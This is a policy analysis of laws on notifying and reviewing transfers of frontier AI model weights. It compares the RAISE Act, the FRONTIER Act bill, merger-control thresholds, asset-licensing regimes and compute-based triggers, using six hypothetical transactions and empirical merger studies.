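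Commerce officials might learn more from another part of the bill, which requires a developer to publish a report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. Deployment includes making a model available to a third party for copying, and the bill lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification. A license that comes with a full copy of the weights would therefore probably require a report even if ownership didn't change. If the parties have to keep the deployment confidential for security reasons, the developer can send the report to the Under Secretary and delay publishing it. The required contents again cover the model, its intended uses and its risk assessments, so an official would learn that somebody was getting a copy but would have to ask who it was.

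The bill contains a power that could stop a transfer, but only in an emergency. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's deployment of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one up to 90, renewable on a fresh finding. Since handing over a copy counts as deployment, the Secretary could in principle suspend a sale of weights, provided somebody warned the department early enough, which a filing on the day of the transfer would not do. Once the weights had reached a buyer that had trained no models, the power would probably be of little use, because it covers the conduct of frontier developers.

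Section 8 would also be the only way any federal actor could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If CFIUS tried to block a sale because the buyer seemed likely to cause a catastrophe soon, the parties could argue that only the Secretary of Commerce may act on that ground. A law that created a waiting period for model transfers would need to rule this argument out.

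None of this is law yet. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the bill, H.R. 9925, was introduced on 23 July 2026 with six sponsors from both parties and went to two House committees. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan, one of the two lead sponsors, released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce this one, and the wording of the registration duty could change when they do.

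Whether New York's rule would survive a federal law depends on which version passes. The July bill bars states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's summary lists the RAISE Act among the laws targeted, although a register of owners doesn't clearly belong to any of these three areas. The November version instead calls for "floor preemption," under which state laws that protect people more than the federal one would stand and weaker ones would be overridden, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A state law that made model transfers wait for review would have a good chance of surviving under that version.

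No federal statute currently overrides state AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast, the administration has instead relied on a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, a legislative framework in March 2026, and a policy statement that the FTC proposed in July. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC can preempt state law. Section 1428 is an unlikely first target for a lawsuit because it requires little more than names and addresses. Unless a court or Congress intervenes in the next few weeks, it will take effect on schedule.

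### Notice in the European Union

Article 14 of the EU's Digital Markets Act shows how a notice duty can be more useful when it requires better information. The Act applies to "gatekeepers," very large platform companies such as Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. A gatekeeper must inform the European Commission of any planned merger or acquisition in which the target provides digital services or enables the collection of data, even if the deal is too small for an ordinary merger filing. It must give notice after signing the deal and before carrying it out. The notice must include the parties' turnover, their fields of activity, the value of the deal and the reasons for it.

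The Commission cannot block a deal under Article 14, and the parties don't have to wait for a reply. The Commission passes the information to the national competition authorities, which can use it to ask the Commission to review the deal under the Merger Regulation. In September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this route in a case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina, holding that national authorities may not refer deals they have no power to review themselves.

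Article 14 would also miss many transfers of models. It covers mergers and acquisitions of control over a business, so a plain license of the weights normally falls outside it, as does any deal by a developer or buyer that isn't a gatekeeper.

### Approval that follows the asset

American law has much stronger rules for nuclear plants, broadcasters and arms makers. Unlike merger law, which starts from the size of a deal, these rules start from a licensed asset or a registered activity, regardless of price.

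Section 184 of the Atomic Energy Act forbids the transfer of a nuclear license "directly or indirectly" unless the Nuclear Regulatory Commission consents in writing. The ban covers sales of the plant, sales of the company that holds the license, and involuntary transfers such as those in a bankruptcy. Before consenting, the commission must obtain full information and find that the transfer complies with the Act. Its rules require the application to cover the buyer's technical and financial qualifications, so a buyer with enough money but no one who can run a reactor would fail. No merger authority would assess whether a buyer of model weights had the equivalent technical qualifications.

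Broadcast licenses work in a similar way. Under section 310(d) of the Communications Act, nobody may transfer a station license, any rights under it, or control of a company that holds one unless the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) finds that the transfer serves the public interest. When the FCC judges the proposed buyer, it may not consider whether somebody else would be a better owner. It aims to decide major cases within 180 days, but nothing happens automatically if it takes longer.

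The public interest standard is broad, which gives the FCC a lot of bargaining power. In July 2025 it approved Skydance's purchase of Paramount, the owner of CBS, after Skydance promised to appoint an ombudsman for complaints of bias at the network and not to run diversity programs. Developers whose models answer political questions would have good reason to fear similar bargaining. The nuclear test seems a better pattern for AI models because it is narrower and focuses on whether the buyer is competent to hold the asset.

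American arms makers must register with the State Department. Section 122.4(b) of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations requires a registered company to give the department at least 60 days' notice before it sells or transfers ownership or control to a foreign person. The rule doesn't require the department's consent, so the parties may close after 60 days if no other law stops them. But the notice gives officials time to bring in CFIUS or to reconsider the company's export licenses. If the buyer is American, the company only has to report the change within five days after it happens.

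The table shows how the notice rules and a licensing rule would apply to the six test transactions, assuming, except where noted, that the developer is privately held and large enough to be covered by both the New York law and the federal bill.

| Transaction | Renewed statement under section 1428 or the FRONTIER Act bill | Consent under a rule for models worded like section 310(d) |
|---|---|---|
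| (a) Sale of all shares | Yes, because the list of owners changes | Yes |
| (b) Sale of the weights in bankruptcy | Yes, if the failing seller is still large enough | Yes, whatever its size |
| (c) Nonexclusive license with a full copy | Probably not, because the developer still owns the model | Yes, because the rule covers "any rights" |
| (d) 49% nonvoting stake and computing contract | Yes, because the investor holds more than 5% | Only if the investor has control in practice |
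| (e) Move to a foreign subsidiary | Only if the subsidiary becomes the owner | Yes, though the FCC uses a short form for such cases |
| (f) Public release | No | Unclear, because nobody in particular receives the model |

The notice rules work least well for (c), the license that gives a new company a working copy of the model. They may also miss (b), because a developer forced to sell its model for $90 million in bankruptcy may well have had less than $500 million of revenue the year before. In that case New York would require nothing.

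A buyer that takes over a radio station without approval may not lawfully use its transmitter, and the FCC can detect the signal if it does. A law on AI model transfers could not simply copy this feature of licensing, because nobody needs a license to run a set of weights and a company can run them in private. To make unapproved transfers worthless, a legislature would have to license the operation of frontier models, which is a much bigger step than reviewing deals.

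Section 1428 and the FRONTIER Act bill go a short way in that direction, because both prohibit a large developer from operating a model without a current statement. A legislature could go further by extending the duty to anyone who holds a frontier model, canceling the statement when the model is transferred, and letting the new holder operate the model only after the office has accepted a new statement. Registration would then work much like a license, though only for holders who obey the law or are easy to find.

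### The argument for waiting

The case for making the parties wait rests on four premises:

1. Some transfers of frontier models would do serious harm.
2. Officials cannot prevent most of that harm by undoing the deal afterward.
3. A reviewer can recognize a harmful transfer before it takes place.
4. Holding up every notified deal costs less than the harm that the reviewer prevents.

It is easier to see how they depend on each other with a little algebra. Let q be the share of notified deals that would be harmful, and H the average harm from such a deal. Let u be the share of the harm that a later order could still prevent, d the chance that the reviewer recognizes the deal in time, and c the average cost of delay per notified deal. Waiting is then worthwhile if

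q × H × (1 − u) × d > c.

The case for waiting can be much weaker if unwinding works. Suppose one deal in 50 would cause $10 billion of harm, a later order could prevent a fifth of that harm, and the reviewer catches half of the harmful deals. The left side comes to $80 million per deal. If a later order could prevent nine-tenths of the harm, the left side would fall to $10 million. These numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out the harmless deals that a reviewer blocks by mistake.

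Evidence for the first premise is mostly forecast. New York's legislators wrote in their explanation of the RAISE Act that "there is concern" that advanced systems could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks. No publicly known sale or license of a frontier model has caused harm close to the Act's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The copies of Meta's first LLaMA model that spread in 2023 did not either, though that model was far weaker than current ones. Still, it is easy to describe how a transfer could lead to such harm. A buyer can cheaply fine-tune away a model's safety restrictions, or guard the files so badly that someone more dangerous steals them. The premise requires only a few such buyers, but someone who thinks frontier models will never help cause a catastrophe should reject the argument at this premise.

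### Orders to undo closed deals

The second premise can be tested on real cases, because governments have recently ordered companies to undo several technology deals after closing.

Meta's purchase of Manus is the case closest to a transfer of AI. Manus makes an AI agent, software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Its founders started the business in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta closed the purchase in December 2025, reportedly for more than $2 billion. China's commerce ministry said in January 2026 that it would examine the deal, and in April the Chinese government used its foreign investment review law to order the parties to unwind it. They were separating by August.

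The government had no trouble detecting the deal, because Meta had announced it, and acted quickly by the standards of these cases. Even so, staff at the two companies could work together for four months, and Meta's engineers could use that time to study how the agent worked. Companies can transfer shares back, return employees to their old employer and close accounts, but they cannot make engineers forget what they have learned. If Meta deleted its copies of Manus's code, Chinese officials would have had to take its word for it, because they have no right to search data centers outside China. An independent auditor could examine the systems Meta showed it but would find it very hard to prove that no copy existed elsewhere.

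Manus is still an imperfect test, because its agent ran largely on models from other developers, including Anthropic's Claude, and it had no frontier model of its own to recover. Its value lay in its staff, its customers and the software that directed the models. Relying on outside models probably made the separation easier in one way, since the product would stop working if those developers ended access. A buyer with a full set of weights could keep running the model without access to the developer's servers.

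The other two orders came from President Trump and concerned hardware. The order against Suirui, the Chinese buyer of Jupiter Systems, came more than five years after the purchase. Trump cited the risk that someone could compromise Jupiter's products, which military and infrastructure customers use, and gave Suirui 120 days to sell. The deadline passed without a sale, which led to the Justice Department's lawsuit. During those five years Suirui owned the company, its designs and its source code. A forced sale ends Suirui's influence over the company, but it cannot undo any copying Suirui did before the sale.

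Even a small deal can be worrying. EMCORE, an American maker of navigation equipment, sold its chip business to HieFo in April 2024 for about $2.9 million. The business made chips from indium phosphide, a semiconductor used in fiber-optic communications. In January 2026 Trump found that a Chinese citizen controlled HieFo and ordered it to give up the assets within 180 days, citing access to EMCORE's know-how and the possible diversion of chips from American customers. Although an inspector can visit the California factory and see who runs it, nobody can inspect what the new owners learned about making the chips in the 20 months before the order.

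| Deal | Closed | Ordered undone | Time in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta and Manus | December 2025 | April 2026 | About 4 months |
| HieFo and EMCORE's chip business | April 2024 | January 2026 | About 20 months |
| Suirui and Jupiter Systems | February 2020 | July 2025 | More than 5 years |

In each of these cases a government was worried enough to issue a public order, so they can't show how often later review works without one. Neither Suirui nor HieFo had filed with CFIUS before closing, and much of the delay probably came from officials finding out late. A notice duty would have fixed that without delaying either deal. The problem in the Manus case was different. Everybody already knew about the deal, so notice would have changed little, and only a standstill would have kept the companies separate while officials decided.

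The second premise is stronger for model weights than in any of the three cases. Copying the files can take less than half an hour, so even an order issued the next morning would come too late to keep them from the buyer. The order could still prevent some of the harm if the buyer were a large company with much to lose, since such a company would probably stop using the model openly. It would do little to stop a buyer that intended to misuse the model or pass it on.

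The premise is weaker when the weights don't move, and sale (a), for example, need not move them. An authority that acted within days could order the new owner to leave the weights where they are and keep its staff away from them. A later sale of the company might then restore the old position fairly well. For security purposes, the HSR Act has this backwards. It delays the $20 billion share sale, which could perhaps be reversed, but will often let a license go ahead at once even though nobody can reverse the copying.

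### What a reviewer could learn in time

A waiting period helps only if the reviewer has enough information to judge the transfer. If a legislature added 30 days to section 1428 and changed nothing else, officials would have only a list of addresses and shareholders to review. They could spot little beyond a buyer on a sanctions list, and only if that buyer owned part of the developer. To recognize a dangerous transfer, they would need the buyer's identity, the rights it is getting, its plans for storing the weights and the results of the developer's own safety tests. The developer and the buyer already have most of this information by the time they sign, so asking for it would add little to the delay.

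Some harmful transfers would still look harmless. A reviewer who checked each of the researchers to whom Meta gave the first LLaMA weights would probably have approved most of them, yet the weights leaked. The reviewer might have noticed, however, that Meta was giving copies to more people than it could watch. This suggests estimating d, the chance of recognizing a harmful deal, separately for different kinds of transfer. It should be fairly high for a single buyer with poor security and low for a respectable buyer whose employee later leaks the files.

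### What delay costs

One objection to the fourth premise is that models age quickly. OpenAI released the full version of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, on 5 December 2024. On 20 January 2025, 46 days later, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, which did about as well on many tests of mathematics and programming. If a foreign company had agreed in early December to buy a copy of o1 and then gone through a full CFIUS case, anyone could have downloaded a comparable model for free before the company received its copy.

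Delay is expensive even for leads that disappear more slowly. If the $2 billion license in (c) lost half its value every six months, a one-month wait would cost 11% of the value, or about $220 million. A five-month wait, the upper end of what Dechert tells clients to allow for a full CFIUS notice, would cost 44%, or about $880 million. Both figures are far above the $80 million benefit in the earlier example.

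However, these figures overstate the loss to society. The developer keeps running the model during the review, and its customers can keep using it. The public loses only what the buyer would have added, perhaps a cheaper service or a new product. Part of the $2 billion pays for staff, whose value doesn't halve in six months. Companies often need weeks between signing and closing anyway, for example to arrange finance or get other approvals.

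If the real loss is a fifth of the private one, a month's wait costs about $44 million and five months about $176 million. At the assumed benefit of $80 million, a one-month wait is worth its cost, but a five-month wait for every deal is not. If nine deals in ten cleared in a month and the tenth took five, the average cost would be about $57 million, still below the benefit. These results depend on the assumptions, and assuming that one in 500 deals is harmful would lead to the opposite answer. But a short wait for most deals and a long one for a few is much easier to defend than open-ended approval for all.

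Rapid progress also weakens the main alternative. If a model's most dangerous months are those before others catch up, a reviewer who starts after closing will spend those months investigating. An order like the one against Suirui, five years after the deal, would concern a model that hardly anyone still wanted. Fast aging therefore makes delay more expensive and later unwinding less useful. It also shortens the time a model needs protection, because blocking a private sale achieves very little once a developer has published an equally capable model.

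A legislature could further reduce the burden of a waiting period by making only the irreversible part of a deal wait. The buyer could pay or lend money at once, and the parties could sign contracts and plan their products, while the weights stayed on the developer's machines and the buyer's staff had no access to them. That way, a developer short of cash would not fail during the review. The buyer would bear the risk of a refusal and would presumably ask for a lower price or a right to a refund. Some deals would still fall through, particularly where the buyer wants only the model and a competitor is about to release a better one.

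## Choosing thresholds for notification

Whether a waiting period is justified depends heavily on which transfers have to wait. If the parties to every software license had to file, almost all the filings would be harmless, and the share of notified deals that would do harm, q in the inequality above, would be close to zero. A rule that covered only multibillion-dollar takeovers would miss most of the ways a model can change hands. The threshold separates deals that the parties must notify from deals they can close without notifying. It should match how dangerous a transfer is as closely as possible, and it should be hard for the parties to move a deal from one side to the other.

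Merger laws mostly base their thresholds on money or market share, while AI laws base theirs on the amount of computing used to train a model, the size of its developer, or both.

| Law | Threshold |
|---|---|
| HSR Act (US), 2026 | Deal value above $535.5 million, or above $133.9 million if the parties are also large enough |
| EU Merger Regulation, main test | Combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion, and EU turnover above €250 million for each of at least two parties |
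| Germany, value test | Deal value above €400 million, substantial operations of the target in Germany, and some turnover conditions |
| Austria, value test | Deal value above €200 million, significant activity of the target in Austria, and some turnover conditions |
| UK merger control | Target's UK turnover above £100 million; or a 25% share of supply that the deal creates or increases; or one party with a 33% share and UK turnover above £350 million |
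| RAISE Act (New York) | Model trained with more than 10^26 operations; heavier duties if the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year |
| FRONTIER Act bill, large developer | Same line for models; over the previous 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending |
| FRONTIER Act bill, very large developer | Same line for models; over the previous 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending |
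| EU AI Act | 10^23 operations for basic duties, 10^25 for the heaviest |

### Price, turnover and market share

The price of a deal is easy to find out, but it reflects what the buyer expects to earn, which can be a poor guide to how much harm the buyer could do. For example, a bankrupt developer's model may sell for little at auction even though it is as capable as it was when investors valued the company at billions.

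The HSR Act also doesn't require a filing for every deal above its lower threshold. Deals worth between $133.9 million and $535.5 million require one only if the parties meet a size test (Lindsay, Stilson and colleagues, 2026, *Increase in HSR Reportability Thresholds and Filing Fees and Other HSR Developments*). One side generally needs at least $267.8 million in assets or annual sales, and the other at least $26.8 million. If the smaller company is the target and is not a manufacturer, only its assets count.

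For this test, companies use the assets on their regular balance sheets, which under American accounting rules exclude nearly all intangible assets that a company has created itself. Model weights that a developer has trained itself are presumably such an asset. A small developer that rents its chips and has spent most of its cash could therefore sell itself for $500 million without filing. Kepler, McClure and Stewart (2024), in *Competition Enforcement and Accounting for Intangible Capital*, estimated that counting the target's intangible assets would add about 263 filings a year, more than half of them for deals between competitors.

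Another exemption covers assets located abroad, unless they produced more than $133.9 million of sales in or into the United States in the seller's last fiscal year. A model that a foreign developer has finished but not released has produced no sales, so it falls below this threshold.

Turnover is an even worse guide to the importance of a young AI company. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, reportedly for about £400 million, when DeepMind had no product on the market. The European Commission did not review the deal, and DeepMind went on to develop Gemini, one of the leading frontier models. According to *Google's Hidden Empire* (2025), the Commission has reviewed only four of Google's more than 250 acquisitions, in part because its thresholds depend on turnover. The Commission approved three of the four without conditions, and the paper argues that lowering the thresholds to review more deals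 would achieve little unless officials also change how they assess them.

Germany and Austria added value tests in 2017 to catch expensive purchases of companies with little turnover, such as Facebook's $19 billion purchase of WhatsApp in 2014. Both countries also require the target to be active locally. This excludes deals unrelated to their markets, but also many purchases of early-stage developers. In November 2023, Germany's competition authority concluded that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI because OpenAI did not have substantial operations in Germany when Microsoft gained influence over it.

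The UK's share-of-supply test is more flexible. The CMA can choose any reasonable description of the goods or services, such as paid access to frontier models, without showing that they form an economic market. But the 25% version applies only if the deal creates or increases the share, so it would not cover an investment firm with no AI business that buys a developer.

### Computing, developer size and tested capability

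Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a language model that uses all its weights for every prediction, it is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU AI Act's upper threshold and below the American threshold.

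This measure is useful for reviewing deals because the developer knows the figure before anyone makes an offer, and the parties cannot bargain it down as they can a price. However, outsiders often have to take the developer's word for it. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. Anthropic's Mythos was not among the three, although its reported ability to autonomously find thousands of software vulnerabilities prompted the White House to consider reviewing models before release. Leading developers rarely publish what an outsider would need for a good estimate, so the true number of models above 10^26 is probably higher.

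Lawmakers add a test of developer size mainly to spare small companies and laboratories. New York originally defined large developers by their computing costs. It later switched to the revenue threshold that California uses, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A single year's revenue is a poor test for transfers because it can miss a failing seller like the one in (b).

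The July version of the FRONTIER Act does somewhat better. According to Rep. Trahan's office, its tiers combine revenue with AI spending and look back three years. A developer that spent $3 billion over three years, earned $200 million and went bankrupt would escape New York's heavier duties but count as a large developer under the bill. A laboratory that spent the same amount and sold nothing would escape both. The buyer is not a factor in either test, although the danger of a transfer depends largely on who the buyer is.

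A threshold based on tested capability would track potential harm most closely. A law could require notification for any model that can, for example, break into well-defended computer networks without help, however much computing its training took. But a test can only show the abilities that the tester manages to bring out, and a buyer with better methods or more money may bring out more. A seller that runs the tests also has a reason not to try very hard. The RAISE Act already requires large developers to define capability levels that could pose a catastrophic risk, but each developer sets its own, so a law that used those levels would favor the developers that set them highest.

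A public tester would be more reliable. CSIS reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release. For those models, a reviewer might have test results before anyone proposed a deal. Testing models from other developers could take weeks, and the parties to a deal would not know whether they had to file until the testers had finished.

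### The six transactions under two rules

The six test transactions all involve a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. Suppose a law required notification of any transfer of control, under the four-power definition, over a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the price. The table compares this rule with the HSR Act.

| Transaction | HSR Act | Rule for models above 10^26 operations |
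|---|---|---|
| (a) Sale of all shares for $20 billion | File | Notify |
| (b) Sale of the weights for $90 million in bankruptcy | No filing, if $90 million is the fair market value | Notify |
| (c) $2 billion nonexclusive license with a full copy, plus 60 staff | No filing, because neither part counts as buying shares or assets | Notify |
| (d) 49% nonvoting stake with an exclusive computing contract | No filing, because the shares carry no votes | Notify only if the investor can read the weights or run the model for itself |
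| (e) Move to a foreign subsidiary | No filing, because the ultimate parent is the same | Notify if the law treats the subsidiary as a new person |
| (f) Public release | No filing, because nobody acquires anything from the developer | Covered on paper, but with no recipient to review |

HSR does not require notification of (c), even though $2 billion is about 15 times the threshold. The FTC office that administers the HSR rules has long held that a nonexclusive license is not an asset, according to HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), and hiring people is not an acquisition either. In December 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion for a nonexclusive license to the technology of Groq, a smaller chip company, and hired many of its key employees. The parties apparently did not file.

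Lowering the HSR threshold would therefore have a limited effect. Even if Congress abolished the minimum price and the size test, the Act would cover only (b) in addition. Covering (c) requires a different trigger, based on what the recipient will be able to do. The compute threshold serves a separate purpose, excluding ordinary software deals, but it is crude. If the same developer built an equally capable model with 9 × 10^25 operations, the rule in the right-hand column would cover none of the six.

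### How companies behave around thresholds

Most of the evidence on behavior around notification thresholds comes from merger control. Congress raised the HSR threshold from $15 million to $50 million, effective February 2001, which allowed economists to compare similar deals before and after they became exempt. Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, did this for mergers completed over 18 years, using deals large enough to require a filing throughout as a comparison group. He separated mergers within one industry, which are more likely to harm competition, from other mergers.

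Notifications fell by 70%, and investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero. Mergers between companies in the same industry then rose sharply, but only among the newly exempt deals. A booming economy should have increased larger mergers too. Wollmann concludes that the old rule had deterred companies from attempting such mergers.

Alec Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepts that the higher threshold led to more mergers but doubts that they did harm. He objects that the industry codes in the study are far broader than real markets, so two companies with the same code may not compete at all. He cites a review of 80 price-fixing indictments in which the industry was at least 100 times the size of the affected market in 52 cases. The government also blocked only about 13 mergers a year before the change and nine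 after it, out of more than 3,000, so the data can't show whether harmful deals it would otherwise have blocked went ahead.

Wollmann's later work on kidney dialysis clinics answers much of this. Patients need treatment several times a week and choose clinics near home, so it is fairly clear which clinics compete. The study, summarized in Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger*, covers about 4,000 changes of clinic ownership between 1996 and 2017, roughly half of them exempt from filing. When a reported deal would have created a highly concentrated local market, the FTC made the companies sell clinics in up to about 90% of cases. For exempt deals, the rate stayed close to zero, even when the buyer gained a local monopoly.

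Patient survival fell by 2 percentage points, from a base of 86%, after the exempt deals that most increased market concentration. Wollmann estimates that requiring notice of every dialysis deal would have produced about $2.1 billion in benefits at a cost of $10 million. That cost includes only the government's work, not the companies' filing costs.

Companies also adjust prices to stay under the threshold. John Kepler, Vic Naiker and Christopher Stewart studied American deals between 2001 and 2019 and found an unusual number just below the HSR threshold (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, 2021). Their full paper, which has the same title, reports about 40% more than expected. The cluster moved each year as the threshold rose, and it was absent for hotels and real estate, where deals are always exempt. Deals just below the threshold more often included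 earnouts, payments that depend on the target's later results and leave the buyer more freedom in stating the deal's value. HSF Kramer notes that pricing a deal just under the threshold is legal, even if the parties do it expressly to avoid filing.

This kind of manipulation seems to require a private target. Aggarwal and Baxamusa (2024), in *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*, studied listed targets, whose market price is public, and found no clustering of deals below the threshold. Mergers just below it still led to larger cuts in research spending and patenting than mergers just above it. An exemption can evidently change what companies do after a deal even when nobody has structured the deal to qualify for it.

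The best-known study in this field, *Killer Acquisitions* (2021) by the economists Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma, examines whether drug companies buy rivals' early projects to shut them down. It uses the upper HSR threshold, $200 million before yearly adjustment, because small drug companies usually fail the size test that applies below it. Deals clustered within 5% below this threshold, but only when the buyer already had a similar project. Just below the threshold, 1.8% of acquired projects reached the market and companies discontinued 94.6%, compared with 9.1% and 83.3% just above it. The same comparison around an invented threshold with a base of $150 million showed no significant difference.

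The comparison of launch rates is based on few launches. The published percentages and test statistics are consistent with two launches among 112 projects below the notification threshold and six among 66 above it. The broader finding, that buyers were less likely to continue a project that overlapped with their own, is based on far more data. The paper estimates that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in its sample were meant to eliminate a future competitor.

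This may not apply as well to technology companies. *Digital (Killer?) Acquisitions* (Ederer, Seibel and Simcoe, 2025) examined 1,200 acquisitions by large technology firms and found that most of the acquired startups held no patents. Innovation tended to rise before a purchase, which suggests that buyers were following a trend. The findings indicate that many such acquisitions spread new technology rather than suppress it.

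For a study it published in 2021, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft to hand over details of deals from 2010 to 2019 that they had not reported under the HSR Act. The companies listed 819 deals, according to Hogan Lovells' *FTC publishes report summarizing findings from study of unreported Big Tech acquisitions*. The FTC analyzed the 616 worth at least $1 million, leaving out hiring deals and patent purchases. Of these, 94 were above the size threshold but may have qualified for other exemptions. Three more would have crossed it if debts the buyer took on had counted toward the price, and nine more if deferred or conditional pay to founders and key employees had counted.

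Even a much stricter way of calculating the price would have left more than 80% of the deals below the notification threshold. The study showed how few of the largest technology companies' acquisitions the agencies had seen in advance, but it could not show whether the deals were harmful, as FTC Commissioner Noah Phillips pointed out at the time.

### From thousands of mergers to a few developers

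Frontier AI has few sellers, and some of its deals are very large. Clustering below a price threshold is unlikely to be a problem in takeovers of leading developers, because the parties could not plausibly present the purchase of a company like xAI, valued at $250 billion, as a $130 million deal. When the price is far above the threshold, the parties can change the deal's legal form more easily than its price. The price studies could not have detected such changes, because they start from deals that databases record as acquisitions, and the FTC's study excluded hiring deals.

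Deterrence is more likely to carry over to model transfers. If a developer knows that officials will review the buyer before it can hand over the weights, it has a reason to turn away a doubtful buyer early. But nobody will be able to measure this effect as Wollmann did, because he had data on tens of thousands of mergers. There may be only a handful of frontier model transfers a year, and a drop from five to three could easily be chance.

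The harm is also different. A drug company that buys a rival's project to close it down does harm by ending the project, whereas the main security worry about model weights is that the buyer will use them or let someone steal them. Evidence that unreported mergers raise prices or reduce research therefore supports the general point that officials miss what nobody tells them, but it can't show how often a small sale of weights would be dangerous.

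The small number of sellers does weaken the argument for having a price threshold. According to Aggarwal and Baxamusa, companies reported 1,637 mergers to the American agencies in 2020, and the agencies investigated 169 of them. Without a minimum price, companies would have to report far more mergers, most of them trivial. Price is a crude way to choose which deals officials review, but merger control covers the whole economy and needs some way to limit the number. A rule limited to a few dozen models could do without a price threshold, and would then cover a bankruptcy sale at any price.

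### Why a fixed compute line ages

Training a model to a given level of ability takes fewer operations over time, as engineers find better training methods and better data. If a threshold is set at the number of operations that separates the most capable models from the rest today, equally capable models will fall below it later.

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of running a model to reach a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Part of this fall comes from cheaper chips and lower prices, so it does not translate directly into training compute. But part also comes from small new models that match large old ones, and small models usually take less compute to train.

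Even a much slower decline would matter. If the training compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, a model as capable as the one in the test transactions would need 3 × 10^26 operations today, 10^26 after one year and about 3.3 × 10^25 after two. The second-year model could change hands without notice. Any dangerous abilities it had would be just as dangerous as if it had taken more compute to train, although blocking one sale achieves less once similar models are widely available.

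The threshold also becomes too broad as developers spend more on training. Ordinary models cross it, and reviewers receive filings about models that are no longer near the frontier. The original HSR threshold of $15 million had a similar problem. Congress had not linked it to economic growth, so more and more deals exceeded it until the 2001 change.

Later training makes the count of operations uncertain. Developers often follow the first training run with long rounds of reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and a program rewards good results. New York counts the original run and any later modifications. The FRONTIER Act bill would count the original run and only substantial modifications, and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set criteria for what is substantial. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then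 adds two rounds of 8 × 10^24 each. New York's total is 1.06 × 10^26, just over the 10^26 threshold. If the Under Secretary considered neither round substantial, the federal total would stay at 9 × 10^25.

A developer could also stay below a compute threshold by selling a model at 9.5 × 10^25 operations and leaving the buyer to finish the training. A notification rule could address this by counting any further training that the parties have planned or that the buyer intends to carry out within, say, a year of the transfer.

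Distillation causes a bigger problem. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens of another model's text takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, a fiftieth of the 3 × 10^26 used for the model in the test transactions. That total is far below the threshold. If the law added the original model's operations, the distilled model would be far above the threshold, but so would every small model trained partly on a frontier model's answers, including ones that run on a phone.

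The early version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models with computing costs of at least $5 million, but New York dropped that provision. CSIS suggests that lawmakers probably saw that it would be difficult to name one technique, since developers may find other ways to make small but powerful models. A Michigan bill instead covers models with computing costs above $5 million if the developer has spent more than $100 million on models in the past year. That would cover cheap models from well-funded developers, whatever the technique, but not a newcomer's model that relied on another developer's expensive model.

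### Keeping the threshold current

The simplest remedy is to revise the figure regularly. The HSR thresholds have risen automatically with national output since 2005, which works because inflation and growth push deal values up. A compute threshold may need to rise or fall. The FRONTIER Act bill would let the Under Secretary raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by rule, but Trahan's summary mentions no power to lower them. Without that power, the office could exempt models that had become ordinary but could not cover a powerful model trained with less compute than the threshold. A better clause would allow the thresholds to be raised or lowered and require a new decision every year.

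Thresholds are always revised somewhat late, so a law also needs a way to cover individual models below them. The EU AI Act lets the European AI Office designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk, which subjects it to the Act's heaviest duties. An early draft of California's law had a slower process. The attorney general would have reported on dangerous smaller developers, and the legislature would have had to pass another act to cover them. For transfers, the equivalent is a power to call in individual deals for review, like the British minister's.

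A call-in power works only if officials hear about the deal, and the American experience is discouraging. The antitrust agencies can challenge mergers below the HSR threshold, yet Wollmann found that they almost stopped investigating newly exempt ones. In *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, he later examined more than 123,000 mergers and found that about 60% had no published price. After the threshold rose, deals without a published price increased by nearly 50% relative to the others. From the buyers' annual accounts, he inferred that most of the unpublished prices were between $10 million and $100 million, a range in which the higher threshold had exempted many deals. Officials would be even less likely to hear about a private license to model weights, because neither party may have any reason to announce it.

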